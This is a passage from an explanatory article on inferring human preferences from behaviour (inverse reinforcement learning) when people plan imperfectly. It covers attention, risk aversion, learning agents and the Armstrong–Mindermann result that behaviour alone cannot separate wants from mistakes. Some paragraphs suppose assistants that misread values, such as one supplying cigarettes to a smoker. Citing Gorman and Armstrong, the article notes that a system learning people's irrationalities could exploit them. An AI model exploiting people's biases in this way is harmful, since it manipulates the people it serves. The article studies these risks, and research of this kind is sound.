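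The other data came from a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. The budget was the number of steps of reasoning about how the other person would understand a description. Here the model did have to infer an unknown, the colour the speaker meant. With players grouped by skill, it was right 84.0 per cent of the time, against 83.9 per cent for noisy rationality. With rounds grouped by difficulty, it was slightly worse than noisy rationality, at 82.7 against 83.5 per cent. A model in which everyone speaks literally reached 83.3 per cent, which left little room for improvement. The fitted budgets still separated the players. The least successful pairs appeared to speak only literally, and the better ones appeared to mix literal and more strategic descriptions.

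### Habits and forgetting

Another way to model limited computation is to charge the expert for departing from a default. Suppose that for a single choice the expert maximises expected reward minus w times the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far the expert's action probabilities lie from a default policy π₀. The best policy is then

P(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) × exp(Q(s,a)/w)

If the default treats all actions equally, this is noisy rationality with β = 1/w. An unequal default represents a habit. For example, with w = 1 and a default that gives smoking a probability of 96 per cent, a smoker whose value for abstaining is 1 higher than for smoking still smokes on 90 per cent of days. Noise alone could not produce that rate. The analyst needs to know the default, because a weaker habit combined with a liking for cigarettes would produce the same rate.

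Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, use a method called inverse bounded rational control. It has three penalties, for departing from default choices, from default assumptions about how the environment works, and from a default way of updating beliefs. The analyst estimates the weight of each penalty from behaviour. Jarrett and colleagues want these weights mainly to give a readable description of the expert, such as how flexible the expert's decisions are or how optimistic the expert's beliefs are. They note that nearly all earlier methods infer a single reward function and treat it as a means of copying the expert.

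Memory is limited too. A visitor to a new city might forget where most of the restaurants are and take a roundabout route to one a few days later. An analyst who assumed perfect memory might conclude that the visitor enjoys the detour or dislikes the restaurants nearby. *More than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) estimates how fast a person's memory decays as they navigate and what they currently believe. In simulations, fewer than 100 steps were enough to recover the true rate of decay. The program was given the environment and had to infer only the memory limit and the resulting beliefs.

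### Overlooking part of the scene

Drivers don't keep every object on the road in mind. Ignoring a car parked on the far side is sensible, while ignoring a patch of ice may not be. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* describes a driver who first picks a set of objects C to attend to, and then plans perfectly for a road that contains only those objects. The driver picks each set with probability

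P(C|s) ∝ exp(V(s,C) − |C| + Σ λᵢφᵢ(C))

V(s,C) is the reward the driver will actually collect by planning with C, and |C| is the number of objects in C, which stands for mental effort. Together these two terms favour noticing the objects that matter. In the last term, which adds bias, φᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i in C, such as ice patches, and λᵢ is the driver's tendency to notice that type. The λ for ice might be positive for someone who learned to drive in North Dakota and negative for someone from southern California.

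The analyst estimates the λs. Since nobody sees which objects the driver had in mind, the probability of a path is a sum over all the sets that might have led to it:

P(path|λ) = Σ P(C|s₁) × P(a₁|s₁,C) × P(a₂|s₂,C) × …

The researchers tested this in a small grid world. The car earns 100 points for reaching its goal, loses 100 for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a cone, and slips sideways on ice 40 per cent of the time. In one scene, a driver with unlimited attention avoids both patches of ice. A driver with λ = −10 for ice crosses the first patch but avoids the second. A driver with λ = −100 crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars.

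They then simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and observed each driver on 125 trips through 25 scenes. The method estimated the biases for ice and cones well but the bias for parked cars less well, because the penalty for a crash outweighs the bias. Suppose that noticing a parked car saves the driver 60 on average. Even with λ = −50, noticing it is better than not noticing it by 60 − 1 − 50 = 9, so the driver notices it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A driver with λ = +50 behaves almost identically. The most dangerous kinds of inattention may therefore be the hardest to measure, at least in drivers who are only mildly prone to them.

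### Whether extra rewards can stand in for inattention

IRL that does not model attention might still explain a driver who overlooks ice, by treating them as someone who enjoys driving on it. The researchers tested this on one scene, using 100 trips by a simulated driver with a bias to ignore ice. They gave the IRL program the true rewards and let it add a bonus for visiting any ice patch and another for ice between two cones. It could also adjust the discount factor, the rate of completely random actions and β.

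Even the best fit was poor. The real driver crossed two patches between cones about equally often, while the fitted one crossed the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted driver was also much more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The bonuses can make ice attractive, but the program still assumes the driver knows about the slipping and plans around it, whereas the real driver overlooked the ice.

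The researchers chose this scene to show that the failure can happen, and they allowed only two kinds of bonus. A more flexible reward function might have matched the trips more closely, but it would have been worse for guiding a driving assistant, because an assistant that acted on the bonus would steer towards ice.

To test the method on realistic traffic, the researchers took ten busy scenes from recordings by Waymo, a self-driving car company, and replaced one car in each with a simulated driver who attends to only one other vehicle. The simulated driver was an existing driving program with all the other vehicles hidden from it. When it could see only the car it needed to overtake, it drove almost normally. When it could see only an irrelevant car behind it, it headed straight for its destination and crashed. The researchers then gave 215 simulated drivers different biases towards three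 features of other vehicles' motion, such as their heading relative to the driver's own. They recovered these biases reliably from 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving.

All these drivers followed the attention model exactly, and the analyst knew what they wanted. Estimating attention and unknown rewards together would be harder, since a driver who passes close to cones may not have seen them or may not mind hitting them. The model also fixes the set of objects a driver notices at the start of a trip, so it can't describe a driver who notices the ice halfway through.

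### Risk aversion and the value of a prize

Ordinary planners rank gambles by their average reward. Priya can choose a book token, worth 4 to her, or a draw that gives her a concert ticket, worth 10, with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. The draw is worth 9 on average. But suppose she judges a gamble by the average of its worst 12.5 per cent of outcomes. For the draw, these consist of the 10 per cent chance of nothing and 2.5 percentage points of the chance of the ticket, so their average is 10 × 2.5/12.5 = 2. With β = 1, she takes the token 88 per cent of the time.

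An analyst who assumes that Priya judges gambles by their average payoff solves 0.9T = 2 for the ticket's value T and concludes that the ticket is worth only about 2.2 to her. If the analyst then has to buy her a present, with no gamble involved, they will choose the token, even though Priya would much prefer the ticket.

Shah and colleagues list risk sensitivity among the biases for which IRL methods already exist, and cite Majumdar and colleagues (2017). That work, and later work by Singh and colleagues, uses *coherent risk measures*. These obey a few consistency rules. For example, doubling every payoff doubles the value of a gamble, and adding a fixed amount to every payoff raises its value by that amount. Every coherent risk measure is equivalent to a worst case over some set U of probability distributions:

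ρ(Z) = the lowest E[Z] under any distribution in U

In the planner, ρ replaces the ordinary average over what might happen next, and the analyst estimates U along with the reward function. If U contains only the true probabilities, the expert uses the ordinary average. If it contains every possible distribution, the expert considers only the worst outcome. Priya's U, which lies between these extremes, contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than eight times as likely as it really is, so she treats the 10 per cent chance of nothing as 80 per cent.

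On this draw, Priya acts exactly like someone who judges bets by their average payoff but thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of getting nothing. Shah and colleagues simulate an expert with a similar false belief, who underestimates how likely the most likely outcome is and makes long detours around dangers it would probably never have met. A second bet on the same draw can distinguish caution from false belief. Suppose it gives Priya the ticket only in the 10 per cent of cases where the first bet gave her nothing. Someone who believed those cases had a probability of 80 per cent would value the bet at 8 and take it over the token. Priya would value it at 0, because her worst eighth of cases now contains no ticket.

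Varying the odds also separates her caution from her liking for the ticket. Suppose that she finds the original draw exactly as good as a sure reward of 2, and that when the chance of nothing falls to 5 per cent, the matching sure reward rises to 6. If she averages the worst share c of outcomes, then

T(1 − 0.10/c) = 2 and T(1 − 0.05/c) = 6

The only solution is T = 10 and c = 1/8. Repeating the first draw a thousand times would determine one of these equations very precisely but leave the ticket's value unknown. The calculation also relies on a rule with a single unknown, c. If U is unrestricted, the analyst needs more gambles, including some with more than two outcomes.

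### Experts who are still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an analyst can infer about the preferences of someone who is still learning them. Suppose Omar has just joined a film service and doesn't yet know whether he prefers thrillers, comedies or westerns. He finds out how much he enjoyed each film, but the analyst sees only what he watched.

The weaker of two assumptions is that Omar is a *no-regret* learner. If R\*(a) is his true enjoyment of genre a, on a scale from 0 to 1, and aₜ is his choice on evening t, then

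max Σ R\*(a) − Σ R\*(aₜ) ≤ f(T)

The first term is the total enjoyment he would have had over T evenings with the best single genre, and the second is the total he did have. The bound f(T) has to grow more slowly than T so that his average loss per evening shrinks to zero.

An analyst who wants only to choose films for Omar can then simply offer him the genre he watched last. This repeats his mistakes one evening late, so the total loss is at most f(T) plus 1 for the first evening's guess. If f(T) is √T, the loss is at most 11 over 100 evenings, or 0.11 an evening, and at most 101 over 10,000 evenings, or about 0.01 an evening. For problems with several states, the analyst repeats the last action the learner took in each state, and the number of states replaces the 1.

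The analyst can't learn much else. Suppose Omar watches a thriller every evening. His enjoyment might be 1 for thrillers and 0 for the other two genres, or it might be ⅓ for all three, and he has no regret in either case. The two reward functions are 0.82 apart in straight-line distance, so for at least one of them the analyst's error must average at least about 0.41 per evening, however long the record. The researchers prove from this example that no method can guarantee an accurate reward function for every no-regret learner. Nor can any method guarantee an accurate prediction of how a noisily rational person with the same tastes would divide their evenings. If the thrillers ran out, the analyst would not know what to offer Omar instead.

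The other assumption gives the analyst more to work with. Omar now chooses by noisy rationality, using his current estimates of how much he likes each genre, and these estimates approach the truth. More exactly, if eₜ is the largest error in his estimates on evening t, the sum of the eₜ grows more slowly than T. He keeps watching some comedies and westerns, and how often he does so shows how much he likes them. The analyst takes pₜ(a), the share of evenings so far on which he chose genre a, and computes

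Rₜ(a) = (1/β) × [ln pₜ(a) − the average of ln pₜ over all genres] + a constant

The constant is arbitrary, because the analyst can infer only differences between rewards from behaviour. The analyst also has to know β. The researchers prove that if Omar's total error grows like √T, then with high probability the analyst's total error grows only slightly faster, so the analyst's average error shrinks to zero.

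Suppose that with β = 1 a fully informed Omar would watch thrillers on 70 per cent of evenings, comedies on 20 per cent and westerns on 10 per cent, so he likes thrillers more than westerns by ln 7 ≈ 1.95. He spends his first 30 evenings choosing evenly among the three and then behaves as if fully informed. After 100 evenings his shares for thrillers and westerns are about 59 and 17 per cent, which gives an estimated difference of 1.24. After 1,000 evenings the estimate is 1.86.

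An analyst who ignored learning would use the same formula, because it fits one noisily rational policy to the whole record. For this kind of learner, ignoring the learning is harmless in the long run but misleading at first. This is a problem for a new assistant, which has to be useful in the first few weeks.

The guarantee weakens when the learner rarely chooses some option, because the bound on the error is divided by the smallest choice probability. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that a noisily rational learner's policy can be predicted with a bound that avoids this weakness. Their results are all theorems, with no data from real learners. The theorems apply only to people who eventually learn, which excludes a smoker who would be better off abstaining but never cuts down.

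### What each model adds, and what data it needs

Each model adds unknowns to the reward function, and a longer record of the same situation often does little to determine them.

| Departure | What the analyst adds | What helps to determine it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited planning | A horizon, or a set of probabilities for different budgets | Goals of similar value that differ in how far ahead one must search |
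| Habits and costly updating | Up to three weights, each with a default | Knowledge of the defaults |
| Forgetting | A rate of memory decay | Returns to places seen earlier |
| Limited attention | A weight for each type of object | Scenes in which overlooking that type changes the route |
| Risk aversion | One number for a worst-share rule, more for a general set U | The same prize at different odds |
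| Learning | Nothing for a no-regret learner, β for a noisily rational one | A long record in which the learner keeps trying every option |

More than one of these departures can explain the same behaviour. Suppose Nora turns left to the tea shop every day. She may prefer tea. Or she may plan only two steps ahead, have overlooked the bookshop, dislike the risk of finding it shut, or never have been inside. The analyst could test these explanations by changing her situation. A sign at her starting point would help if she had overlooked the bookshop, a guarantee that it is open would remove the risk, and one free visit would show her what it is like. If she knows all this and still turns left when the bookshop offers a very large prize, a short planning horizon becomes the most likely explanation.

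## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

The tests for Nora's left turn work because the analyst begins with a short list of explanations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an analyst who has no such list, and knows nothing about how rational the expert is, cannot use behaviour alone to rule out anything the expert might want.

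To isolate the difficulty, they give the analyst every other kind of knowledge. The analyst knows the environment and the expert's complete policy, meaning what the expert would do in every state, so further watching would add nothing. All rewards lie between −1 and 1. A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with the policy π if

p(R) = π

A planner and a set of wants are compatible with the expert's behaviour if someone with both would behave exactly as the expert does. The analyst has to decide which compatible pair is right.

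### Any reward function fits any behaviour

For any policy and any reward function, however absurd, we can define a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. This planner and reward function are together compatible with the policy, which proves that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Assuming that the expert is noisily rational does not help the analyst notice a mistake. Rawat and Rust point out that the reward function r(s,a) = ln π(a|s) reproduces any policy perfectly if the expert plans with the soft Bellman equation and β = 1. The value of every state is then ln 1 = 0, so only immediate rewards affect the choice of action. For the person who smokes on nine days out of ten, the rewards are −0.1 for smoking and −2.3 for abstaining, the same difference of 2.2 as before. Since a perfect fit exists for any behaviour in which every action has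 a nonzero probability, it is not evidence that the expert is noisily rational.

An assistant that has to act despite this ambiguity can do very badly. Suppose it must choose between options A and B for the expert, where one is worth 1 and the other −1. Picking the wrong one gives a regret of 2, the largest possible. If the assistant picks A with probability q, its average regret is 2(1 − q) when A is the good option and 2q when B is. These add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. Similarly, in longer tasks, the assistant's regret under any reward function R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function consistent with the expert's behaviour therefore makes its regret at least half of the worst possible.

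NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published its reviews of an earlier draft. One reviewer objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound in 2017 for agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. The reviewer thought the main new contribution was the argument about simplicity, described below.

### Degenerate pairs

Suppose a smoker smokes every evening and then phones their sister. People who know the smoker believe the smoker wants to quit and enjoys the calls. The table shows this explanation and four others that fit the behaviour equally well. Abstaining and not phoning are each worth 0 in every row.

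| Pair | Planner | Smoking | Phoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Smokes regardless, otherwise picks the better option | −1 | 1 |
| Indifferent | Does the same thing whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | Picks the option with the higher immediate reward | 1 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the option with the lower immediate reward | −1 | −1 |
| Reversed | Smokes regardless, otherwise picks the worse option | 1 | −1 |

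Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs *degenerate*. An analyst can construct them for any policy without understanding anything about the expert. The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the expert does and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy pair reverses the sign of those rewards and assumes the expert always picks the worst option.

An assistant that believed the indifferent pair would have no reason to help with anything. If it believed the greedy pair, it would supply cigarettes as readily as it placed the calls. If it believed the anti-greedy pair, it would help the smoker quit, but only by accident. It would also try to stop them from phoning, eating and sleeping.

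The greedy pair is probably the most tempting of these because it assumes a perfectly rational expert. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) warns that a system trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and optimise for them. It adds that a system that correctly learned people's irrationalities could use them to exploit people.

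### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

An analyst can get around many results of this kind by preferring simple explanations. Every past sunrise is compatible with the sun failing to rise tomorrow, but the simplest rule that fits is that it rises every day. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether the same preference would identify the right planner and reward function. They measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop can print it.

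Suppose the shortest program for any compatible pair is 1,000,000 characters long. Adding an instruction that applies the planner to the reward function turns it into a program for the policy, and a few more lines turn that into a program for a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, those lines give a reward of 1 to the action the policy picks and 0 to the others, then select the action with the highest reward. If these additions take 300 characters, the greedy pair needs at most 1,000,300. The same goes for the other two degenerate pairs, so all three are close to the shortest possible length.

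The reversed pair is a separate problem. It is the reasonable pair with both the reward function and the planner negated, where the negated planner, −p, treats every reward function R as −R. The two negations cancel, so the behaviour stays the same. Because the reasonable and reversed pairs differ only by two minus signs, they have similar complexity, although their reward functions favour opposite outcomes.

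The two pairs can be similar in complexity and still differ greatly in probability. If the analyst halves the prior probability for each extra bit of length, a difference of ten bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. But the theorem does not establish which pair is shorter, and a planner that looks for the lowest value takes no more code than one that looks for the highest. Observation cannot correct the odds either, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

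Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time as well as length would penalise the greedy pair, which runs the policy once for every available action, but not the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the indifferent pair, whose rewards are all zero, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an analyst could still combine those pairs, for instance by treating the smoker as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

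### What is proved and what is conjectured

These results depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the reasonable pair, making that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as adding a minus sign or finding the highest reward take little code. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but there is no accepted general definition of a reasonable language. The restriction seems fair, since nobody could design the special language without already knowing the right pair.

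The theorems also do not settle whether the reasonable pair is close to the shortest possible length. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is not and give three arguments for this.

Their main argument is that a reasonable pair contains a great deal of information about mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because the expert never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and every action is a mistake under the anti-greedy pair.

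People who see the same behaviour judge it differently, which suggests that behaviour alone is not enough to separate wants from mistakes. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In another experiment, people disagreed about which answers to a puzzle about gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Philosophers and economists have also long searched for a simple rule that derives wants from behaviour, without finding one.

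These arguments are not conclusive. If brains work by combining wants with a flawed planner, the reasonable pair might be the shortest description of what people do. The degenerate pairs would have to contain that description to reproduce the policy, so they would be slightly longer. The complexity of human bias does not refute this, because human behaviour is complex too. The failure of a long search is also weak evidence, since physicists have not found a complete theory of nature either, and few of them conclude that simplicity is a bad guide.

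One NIPS reviewer made the related complaint that the draft assumed, without justification, that the facts about mistakes remain complex even for someone who knows the whole policy. The reviewer considered this a strong assumption, but the researchers' reply was convincing enough that the reviewer raised the paper's score. Another reviewer complained that the paper had no experiments and said that existing methods perform well enough in practice, even though they aren't guaranteed to find the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that IRL can work well on many well-specified problems. The point about practical performance has less force when the aim is to improve on what the expert does.

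The result about the reversed pair is the more secure part of the argument because it does not depend on the conjecture. The reversal matters because an assistant needs to know whether it is helping the smoker or harming them. Swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" for electric charge also changes no prediction, but nothing that physicists care about depends on those labels.

### A harder question than prediction

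Christiano makes a similar case without theorems in "The easy goal inference problem is still hard". In the easy version, the analyst has unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open.

A complete table of a person's behaviour would be enough to imitate them, but it would not show which of their decisions are mistakes. Christiano thinks that if there were a principled answer to what the brain optimises, it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values. Progress in cognitive science might show that the question was never well defined.

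*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if a person's values cannot be compared on a single scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, there is no true reward function to find. It also objects that IRL treats facts about what people do as if they settled what an AI system should do. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the second does not follow logically from the first, a point that goes back to David Hume, and conclude that the analyst has to supply the missing assumptions.

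### Why experiments need assumptions too

Observing the expert in different environments removes some of the ambiguity in IRL. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can determine the rewards up to a constant. That result requires the analyst to know how the expert plans. When the planner is unknown, behaviour across any number of environments can be treated as one larger policy, and all the degenerate planner-reward pairs still fit it.

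Armstrong illustrates this with an auction in *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best to bid what the item is worth to them. The announcer mentions either 60 or 0 and then offers milk chocolate, described as "sweet", or dark chocolate, described as "sour". One bidder offers these amounts:

| Number mentioned | Milk chocolate | Dark chocolate |
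|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

The bidder may value milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30, with an irrelevant number pulling each bid up or down by €10. Or they may have no bias and enjoy naming a price close to a number they have just heard. They may also prefer dark chocolate, but raise their bid by €10 for anything called "sweet" and lower it by €10 for anything called "sour". Armstrong lists six such combinations of preferences and biases.

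An analyst could let the bidder choose the number that the announcer mentions. Someone who knows about their bias might choose their own valuation, so that the number does no harm. Someone who enjoys matching numbers might choose 0, to get that enjoyment while naming a low price. But even if the bidder chose their own valuation, the analyst could still call them perfectly rational by adding a reward for that choice. Most people would find this contrived, but they would be relying on background knowledge that doesn't come from the bids, for instance that people want money and sometimes notice their own biases.

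### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann call such background knowledge *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions about which wants are plausible and what counts as acting sensibly.

Perhaps the most natural assumption is that the expert plans nearly optimally, meaning that their planner would do fairly well for most reward functions. This excludes the indifferent, anti-greedy and reversed planners, but not the greedy pair, because picking the higher reward is the best way to make a one-step choice. An analyst who used only this assumption would therefore conclude that the smoker wants to smoke. To avoid this, the analyst needs evidence from other situations, such as whether the smoker accepts an offer to lock the cigarettes away, and some limit on how much the reward function can change between situations. The assumption is false for anyone whose bias dominates their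 choices, as the smoker's does.

Another option is to assume that some rewards are known. If the analyst knows that the smoker values the phone calls, only the reasonable and greedy pairs in the table remain. But this leaves the cigarettes unexplained, because a planner can in principle treat every reward function differently. The analyst therefore also has to assume that the expert uses the same planner across tasks. The analyst can then learn the planner from tasks with known rewards and apply it to the others. Reddy and colleagues used this approach to learn experts' false beliefs about controls, and other researchers have built algorithms that learn the whole planner this way.

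Assuming the same planner across tasks helps less when no rewards are known. If the expert behaves differently on different tasks in the same surroundings, this assumption rules out the indifferent pair, because a planner that ignores rewards would behave the same way each time. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs remain possible, because each can use a new reward function for every task.

Both assumptions can fail. The analyst may tell the expert to win a game that the expert doesn't care about, and then mistake boredom for poor planning. Or the expert may plan differently in different parts of life, like a smoker who plans journeys carefully but neglects their health. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) states that learning from known rewards requires the training behaviour to come from the same distribution as the behaviour the system later interprets.

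The analyst can also rely on shared human judgements about mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can infer what someone is trying to do even when the attempt fails. Armstrong and Mindermann reason that because their theorem also applies to human observers, people who agree about someone's mistakes must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* describes this as a stance in which we treat others as having preferences without assuming they pursue them rationally.

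If observers agreed that each cigarette was a mistake, their judgements would rule out the greedy explanation of the smoker. Such judgements are unreliable where observers disagree or share a blind spot. Asking the smoker does not fully solve this, because people's assessments of their own values can change with something as minor as the order of the questions. A judgement that someone has made a mistake therefore also reflects the culture and history of the person judging.

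### Asking about what a demonstration leaves out

What people say they want is often the most useful extra evidence. Speech is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it, and some planner would make the smoker say "I want to quit" without meaning it. These statements help because the analyst assumes that people usually mean what they say and know something about what they want.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use a conversation to separate indifference from inattention. Their example is a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the distance to a nearby laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to think about it. In their model, the probability of a route is

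P(route) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(route))

where φᵢ measures a feature of the route, such as its distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently they attend to it. If θ is 0 and β is 1, the product is 0. If θ is 2 and β is 0, the product is also 0, so the demonstrations look the same.

The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It compares this variation with that in simulated demonstrations, some of which optimise the feature while others ignore it. A language model supplies a prior about which features people are likely to care about. The robot then tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. If attention rises to β = 1, the indifferent person's product stays at 0, while the other person's rises to 2.

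In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, Merker and colleagues found that these targeted requests recovered the reward function better than random requests or simply collecting more demonstrations. People also gave more informative demonstrations after hearing the explanation than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance. The method assumes that people will act on what they care about once they are reminded of it. This is reasonable for a forgotten laptop, but not for a smoker who thinks about every cigarette and still smokes.

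The person giving the demonstrations can also explain them. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with instructions such as "Stay away from my laptop", which help show which parts of the scene matter. In simulation and on a robot arm, it needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that also used language.

### Choices made under uncertainty

When the right answer is obvious, people with very different values make the same choice. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the tests left no doubt, every doctor would treat the patients who were having one and send the others home. Their decisions would reveal nothing about how they weigh a missed heart attack against unnecessary treatment.

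Suppose instead that the doctor knows only the probability q that the patient is having a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who doesn't need it and 1 − c the loss from missing a heart attack. The best policy is to treat whenever q is at least c. If the doctor sends home a patient with a risk of 8 per cent and treats one with a risk of 12 per cent, c lies between 0.08 and 0.12. The doctor therefore considers a missed heart attack about 7 to 12 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. Laidlaw and Russell prove that halving the error in the estimate of c takes roughly twice as many observed decisions. Cases where q is close to c help most.

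The approach can also handle some doctors who make systematic mistakes. Suppose a doctor treats a patient because a blood test indicates a 15 per cent risk of a heart attack, but ignores a heart trace that would have lowered the risk to 2 per cent. An analyst who assumes that the doctor used both results infers that a missed heart attack is at least 49 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. If the analyst knows that the doctor ignored the trace, the same decision implies only that it is at least 5.7 times as bad. Laidlaw and Russell show that c can often be recovered exactly despite such mistakes. Under a further technical condition, this works even when the analyst doesn't know in advance which information the doctor ignored.

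This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because the analyst assumes that the doctor makes the best decision they can from the information they consider, and that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one. The second assumption excludes the reversed pair, in which the doctor wants patients to die and is bad at achieving it. Both assumptions seem safe for most doctors. However, the results are theorems about single yes-or-no decisions with known probabilities, and the paper does not test them on real doctors.

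### Looking at how the expert decides

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that information about how someone reaches a decision could also help. They imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who must call or fold against an opponent who has been betting confidently. The player would call whether they wanted to win money or to flatter the opponent by losing. A player who wants money calls because the strong hand makes a win likely, while one who wants to lose calls because the opponent's confidence suggests an even stronger hand.

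If both players were computer programs, their code would differ. The first would calculate the chance of winning from the cards and call if it was high, while the second would estimate it from the opponent's behaviour and call if it was low. An analyst could tell them apart from the code, provided the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represented that chance. Nothing in a human brain is labelled, so the analyst would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents the opponent.

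## Learning the expert's planning method from data

A neural network might learn to copy a person's way of planning, which cannot be observed directly. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated experts. They trained a network to imitate the expert's planning, including any biases, and then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the expert's behaviour.

Learning the expert's planning method from data doesn't require a list of possible biases. But if the planner is unrestricted, any reward function can fit any behaviour, so the analyst still has to assume something about the expert. Shah and colleagues tried two assumptions separately, one that the analyst already knows the rewards on some tasks and the other that the expert plans nearly optimally.

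### A trainable planner

A standard planning method called *value iteration* starts by giving every state a value of zero and then improves these values in rounds. Each round uses the same calculation as for a myopic expert and extends the planning horizon by one step.

On Nora's street, with the tea shop worth 4, the bookshop worth 10 and a discount factor of 0.8, the values of the middle squares change as follows.

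| Round | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 8 | 10 |

In each round, a square's new value depends only on the squares next to it, so the bookshop takes three rounds to affect square 2.

*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) showed that a neural network can do this calculation on a map. Networks that recognise images slide a small grid of weights across a picture and compute a weighted sum at each point. In a value iteration network, the picture is a map of rewards and current values. Each action has its own grid of weights, which represent the discounted probabilities of ending up on each neighbouring square. The weighted sum for an action is its Q, and the highest Q on each square becomes the square's new value. The network repeats this step a fixed number of times, then converts the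 final Qs into a probability for each action.

The network is *differentiable*, meaning that one can calculate how a slight change in any weight would alter the predicted actions. A training program can therefore adjust the weights gradually until the predictions match recorded behaviour, and the weights can take on some of the expert's biases. If the weight for a step right on Nora's street fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the network would predict that she turns left, as an impatient person would. If part of that weight moved to the square on her left, the network's plans would match those of someone who expects to slip.

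Tamar and colleagues trained their planning network on optimal routes and tested it on new maps. On 28 × 28 maps it reached the goal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a network without built-in planning. The planning network mispredicted slightly more individual moves, 11 per cent against 9, but its errors fell on less important parts of the route.

### Learning the planner and inferring the rewards

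An analyst can use the same network to learn either how the expert plans or what the expert's rewards are. If the analyst knows the rewards, the training program holds them fixed and adjusts the network's weights until it predicts the expert's actions. If the analyst knows how the expert plans, the program holds the weights fixed and adjusts the rewards instead.

The *known-rewards method* first trains the network on behaviour where the rewards are known, then uses it to infer rewards that are unknown. Suppose Nora has walked several streets where the analyst knew the value of every prize, and she behaved as if each step of delay reduced a prize's value by 40 per cent. Training brings the network's weights to near 0.6. If she then turns right on a street where the prizes are unknown, the analyst can infer from the network that the bookshop is worth at least 2.8 times as much to her as the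 tea shop.

In a 2020 interview with Shah, Filan suggested creating known rewards by paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets are exactly twice as good as one for anyone who maximises expected value. Some biased experts don't, such as one who judges a gamble by its worst outcomes and so might see no value in either one ticket or two.

The *optimal-start method* needs no known rewards. The analyst simulates optimal experts on random maps and trains the network to copy them. The analyst then uses this network to make a first estimate of the rewards behind the real expert's behaviour, and the program adjusts the network's weights and the estimated rewards together. The analyst hopes training will end at a planner close to the optimal one it started from, rather than one that seeks out the worst outcomes.

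Filan pointed out that starting from optimal planning is an odd way to express the assumption that people plan nearly optimally, because the assumption's strength then depends on details such as how long training lasts. A penalty for moving away from the optimal weights would be easier to control. Shah agreed, and explained that starting from optimal planning was the first approach that came to mind.

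Both methods also assume that the expert plans the same way on similar tasks. In practice, Shah and colleagues used one network for all tasks, with a small penalty on large weights to keep it simple.

### Twelve kinds of simulated expert

The experiments used random 14 × 14 grids. Seven squares had positive or negative rewards, walls covered up to half of the grid, and the agent sometimes moved sideways instead of in its chosen direction.

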